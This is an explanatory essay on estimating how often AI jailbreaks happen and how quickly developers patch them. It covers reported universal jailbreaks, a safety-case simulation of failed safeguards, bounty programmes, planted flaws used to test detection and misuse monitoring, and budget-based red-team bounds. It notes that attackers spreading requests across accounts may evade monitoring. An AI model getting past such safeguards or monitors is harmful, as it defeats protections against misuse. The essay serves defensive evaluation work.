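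A few cases can't support precise estimates. If a developer has seen four bypasses in a year, the true rate could be from about one to ten a year. If those four took an average of ten days to close, the true average could be between 5 and 37 days, and the share of bypasses that stay open longer than 30 days could be from about 0.1% to 44%.

### How quickly do developers fix jailbreaks?

Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of individual cases, most of which lack a start date or an end date. The dates are best documented for Claude Fable 5. Its bypass was usable on the public model for about three days before Anthropic cut off access, and a repaired version returned 19 days later. Closing the bypass therefore took about three days if switching the model off counts, or about three weeks if only a repair counts. CNAS writes that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately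 fix the jailbreak and disable access. Without the government's directive, the bypass might have stayed open until the repair, a new classifier, was ready.

CNAS also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, but gives no date for a fix. According to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*, the next model, GPT-5.6, has additional detection systems. Davies has described how his team at the institute finds jailbreaks, reports them and works with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix them. The companies probably fix these jailbreaks faster than average, because the team has direct contact with the people who fix them.

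Other people who find jailbreaks can wait much longer. Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote the article on jailbreak disclosure with Gleave, sent a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address in October 2025. By August 2026 he had received only an automated reply. xAI could have fixed the problem without telling him, so this shows only that its response was slow.

A developer's own record of a fix may also be wrong. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes a researcher who reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude. He says Anthropic marked both "resolved", but one still worked with the same prompts when he retried it shortly before the company's stock market listing. This is one person's account, but if it is right, the record would show a quick fix for a jailbreak that was never fixed. A developer can guard against this by rerunning every "resolved"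 jailbreak, with variations, after each update.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and that non-disclosure agreements keep the public from learning how quickly they respond. They propose an independent clearing house that would publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks and the time each developer takes to fix them. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities took an early step by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. Dated reports held by a third party would give outsiders a date from which to time each repair, but only for jailbreaks that somebody reports.

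### When a universal jailbreak suddenly appears

In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues estimate how long a developer would have to respond if the safeguards suddenly failed. They simulate a deployment in which novices start misuse attempts at random times and, on a chosen day, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. They run the simulation many times and record how often attempts succeed before and after that day.

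With the example figures, the yearly risk takes three months to cross the acceptable threshold, mostly because attackers still have work to do after getting past the safeguards. The hypothetical developer promises to fix the problem within one month by improving the safeguards or, in the extreme case, restricting access.

The simulation rests on three assumptions:

- Once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves like one that never had any.
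- An attacker's progress depends only on the current chance of success and on the assistant in use. Someone who has reached a 5% chance continues from the 5% point on the faster curve for an assistant without safeguards.
- The jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse or when they start.

The first assumption is cautious because a real jailbreak often makes answers worse. The third is not cautious, although new attackers drawn by the news would need weeks or months of work before they became dangerous. The news could have a quicker effect on people already making attempts, since someone about to give up might carry on after hearing that the safeguards had failed. The simulation leaves this out because it uses the same distribution of attempt lengths before and after the jailbreak.

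The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix appears to count early progress twice. If an attacker's chance is 5% when the jailbreak appears and grows by one percentage point a week, it should be 9% four weeks later, but the code as printed adds the two figures and gives 14%. This would overstate the risk, so the true delay with the same inputs would be longer than three months.

The margin is still narrower than it looks, because the promised month starts only when the developer identifies the problem. With a three-month delay, the developer has about two months to notice the jailbreak. If a jailbreak took 109 days to get from Discord to public websites, as one family of prompts did, it would appear on those websites only after the risk had crossed the threshold.

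Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and accept that it would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast harms as an open problem. Being exposed to them even 10% of the time may be unacceptable, and a developer would have to prevent universal jailbreaks rather than fix them quickly. Cyberattacks may often be this fast. The simulation is better suited to slower harms, such as a weapon that takes months to build.

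### Turning a bounty into a repeated survey

The permanent bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic could supply much of the missing data. Both accept applications continuously, and Anthropic lists "continuous assessment" of its safeguards among its programme's aims. But results from different periods may not be comparable, as they would be in a repeated survey, because both the bounty hunters and the model change. OpenAI, for example, moved its programme to GPT-5.6 within weeks of announcing it.

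Keeping an old version as a control would separate changes in attackers from changes in safeguards. Suppose testers take 30 hours on average to break the January version in January. In July, comparable new testers take 10 hours to break the January version and 20 hours to break the July version. Testers have then become three times as fast, and the new safeguards are twice as strong as the old ones. Without the control, the fall from 30 hours to 20 would look as if the safeguards had become weaker. The July testers must be new because the January group has already practised on the old version. The developer also has to recruit in the same way each time and record the hours of testers who fail.

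A developer can estimate how much its testers miss by planting flaws it already knows. It could restore ten old flaws in a private test copy without telling the testers which ones. If they find eight of the ten, and also 12 kinds of bypass that nobody planted, the estimated total number of unplanted kinds is 12/0.8, or 15. With only ten planted flaws, the detection rate could be anywhere between 44% and 97%, so the total could be as high as 27. The estimate is too low if unplanted flaws are harder to find than planted ones, which is probably true because somebody has already found the old flaws before.

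Planted cases can also test misuse monitoring. Authorised testers would use a known bypass from ordinary-looking accounts, and the developer would check whether the monitoring team noticed and how long it took. If the team caught 45 of 50 planted cases and 18 real ones, the estimated total of real cases would be about 20, with a range of 19 to 23 to allow for chance error in the detection rate. The estimate holds only if real attackers are as easy to detect as the testers, and an attacker who spreads requests over several accounts may be much harder to detect. Anthropic's bounty is also meant to test whether its monitoring can detect vulnerabilities, but the programme page gives no detection rate.

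Clymer and colleagues suggest a similar way to measure patching when jailbreaks are rare. Whenever a tester finds one, the developer makes several variations and gives each to a different tester. One discovery then produces several observations of how long a jailbreak keeps working despite the patches. The observations aren't fully independent, because all the variations come from the same idea.

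### Bounds instead of estimates

A developer that can't estimate how good attackers are can try to make its testers better than them. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, testers know at least as much about the safeguards as attackers would. They can search for months, use other AI models, and spend a cash budget, including on jailbreaks from black markets. If attackers are weaker in every relevant respect, the testers' results give an upper bound on each attacker's chance of success.

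Grading can also be more or less cautious. The most realistic option is to hide the right answers from testers and penalise wrong submissions, since a real attacker who relied on a wrong answer would lose time. A more cautious option, which the safety case adopts, lets testers resubmit without penalty as often as every five minutes. The most cautious option gives testers the right answers in advance, so that they can see at once where the model is wrong and keep trying. Each step towards caution makes it easier for testers to succeed, which makes the bound safer but the test less like a real attack.

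Testers can set a bound without forecasting who will attack, but the bound depends on the resources they had. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. This is more useful than "no universal jailbreak found" because a reader can compare it with an attacker's budget. A novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case may have almost $30,000, so could afford to search for longer than FAR.AI did. The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack that FAR.AI tried, and it may weaken as better tools make searching cheaper.

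Extra time, money and information help testers do more of what they already know how to do, but they don't help with a bypass that needs a skill no tester has. Suppose one person in 10,000 has that skill. A pool of 500 testers then has a 95% chance of including nobody with it, even if each tester gets ten times as many hours. The chance that at least one person has the skill is 0.2% among 20 serious attackers and 86% among 20,000 curious users, any of whom could publish what they find.

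This can happen to many developers at once. The Indian Express reports that researchers in Italy used a single unusual idea to get past the safeguards of 31 AI systems, although companies spend months adding protections. Clymer and colleagues recommend recruiting testers from more varied backgrounds, which makes such a surprise less likely. Varied recruitment can't produce a strict upper bound, because the developer would have to know which skills matter before anyone had used them.
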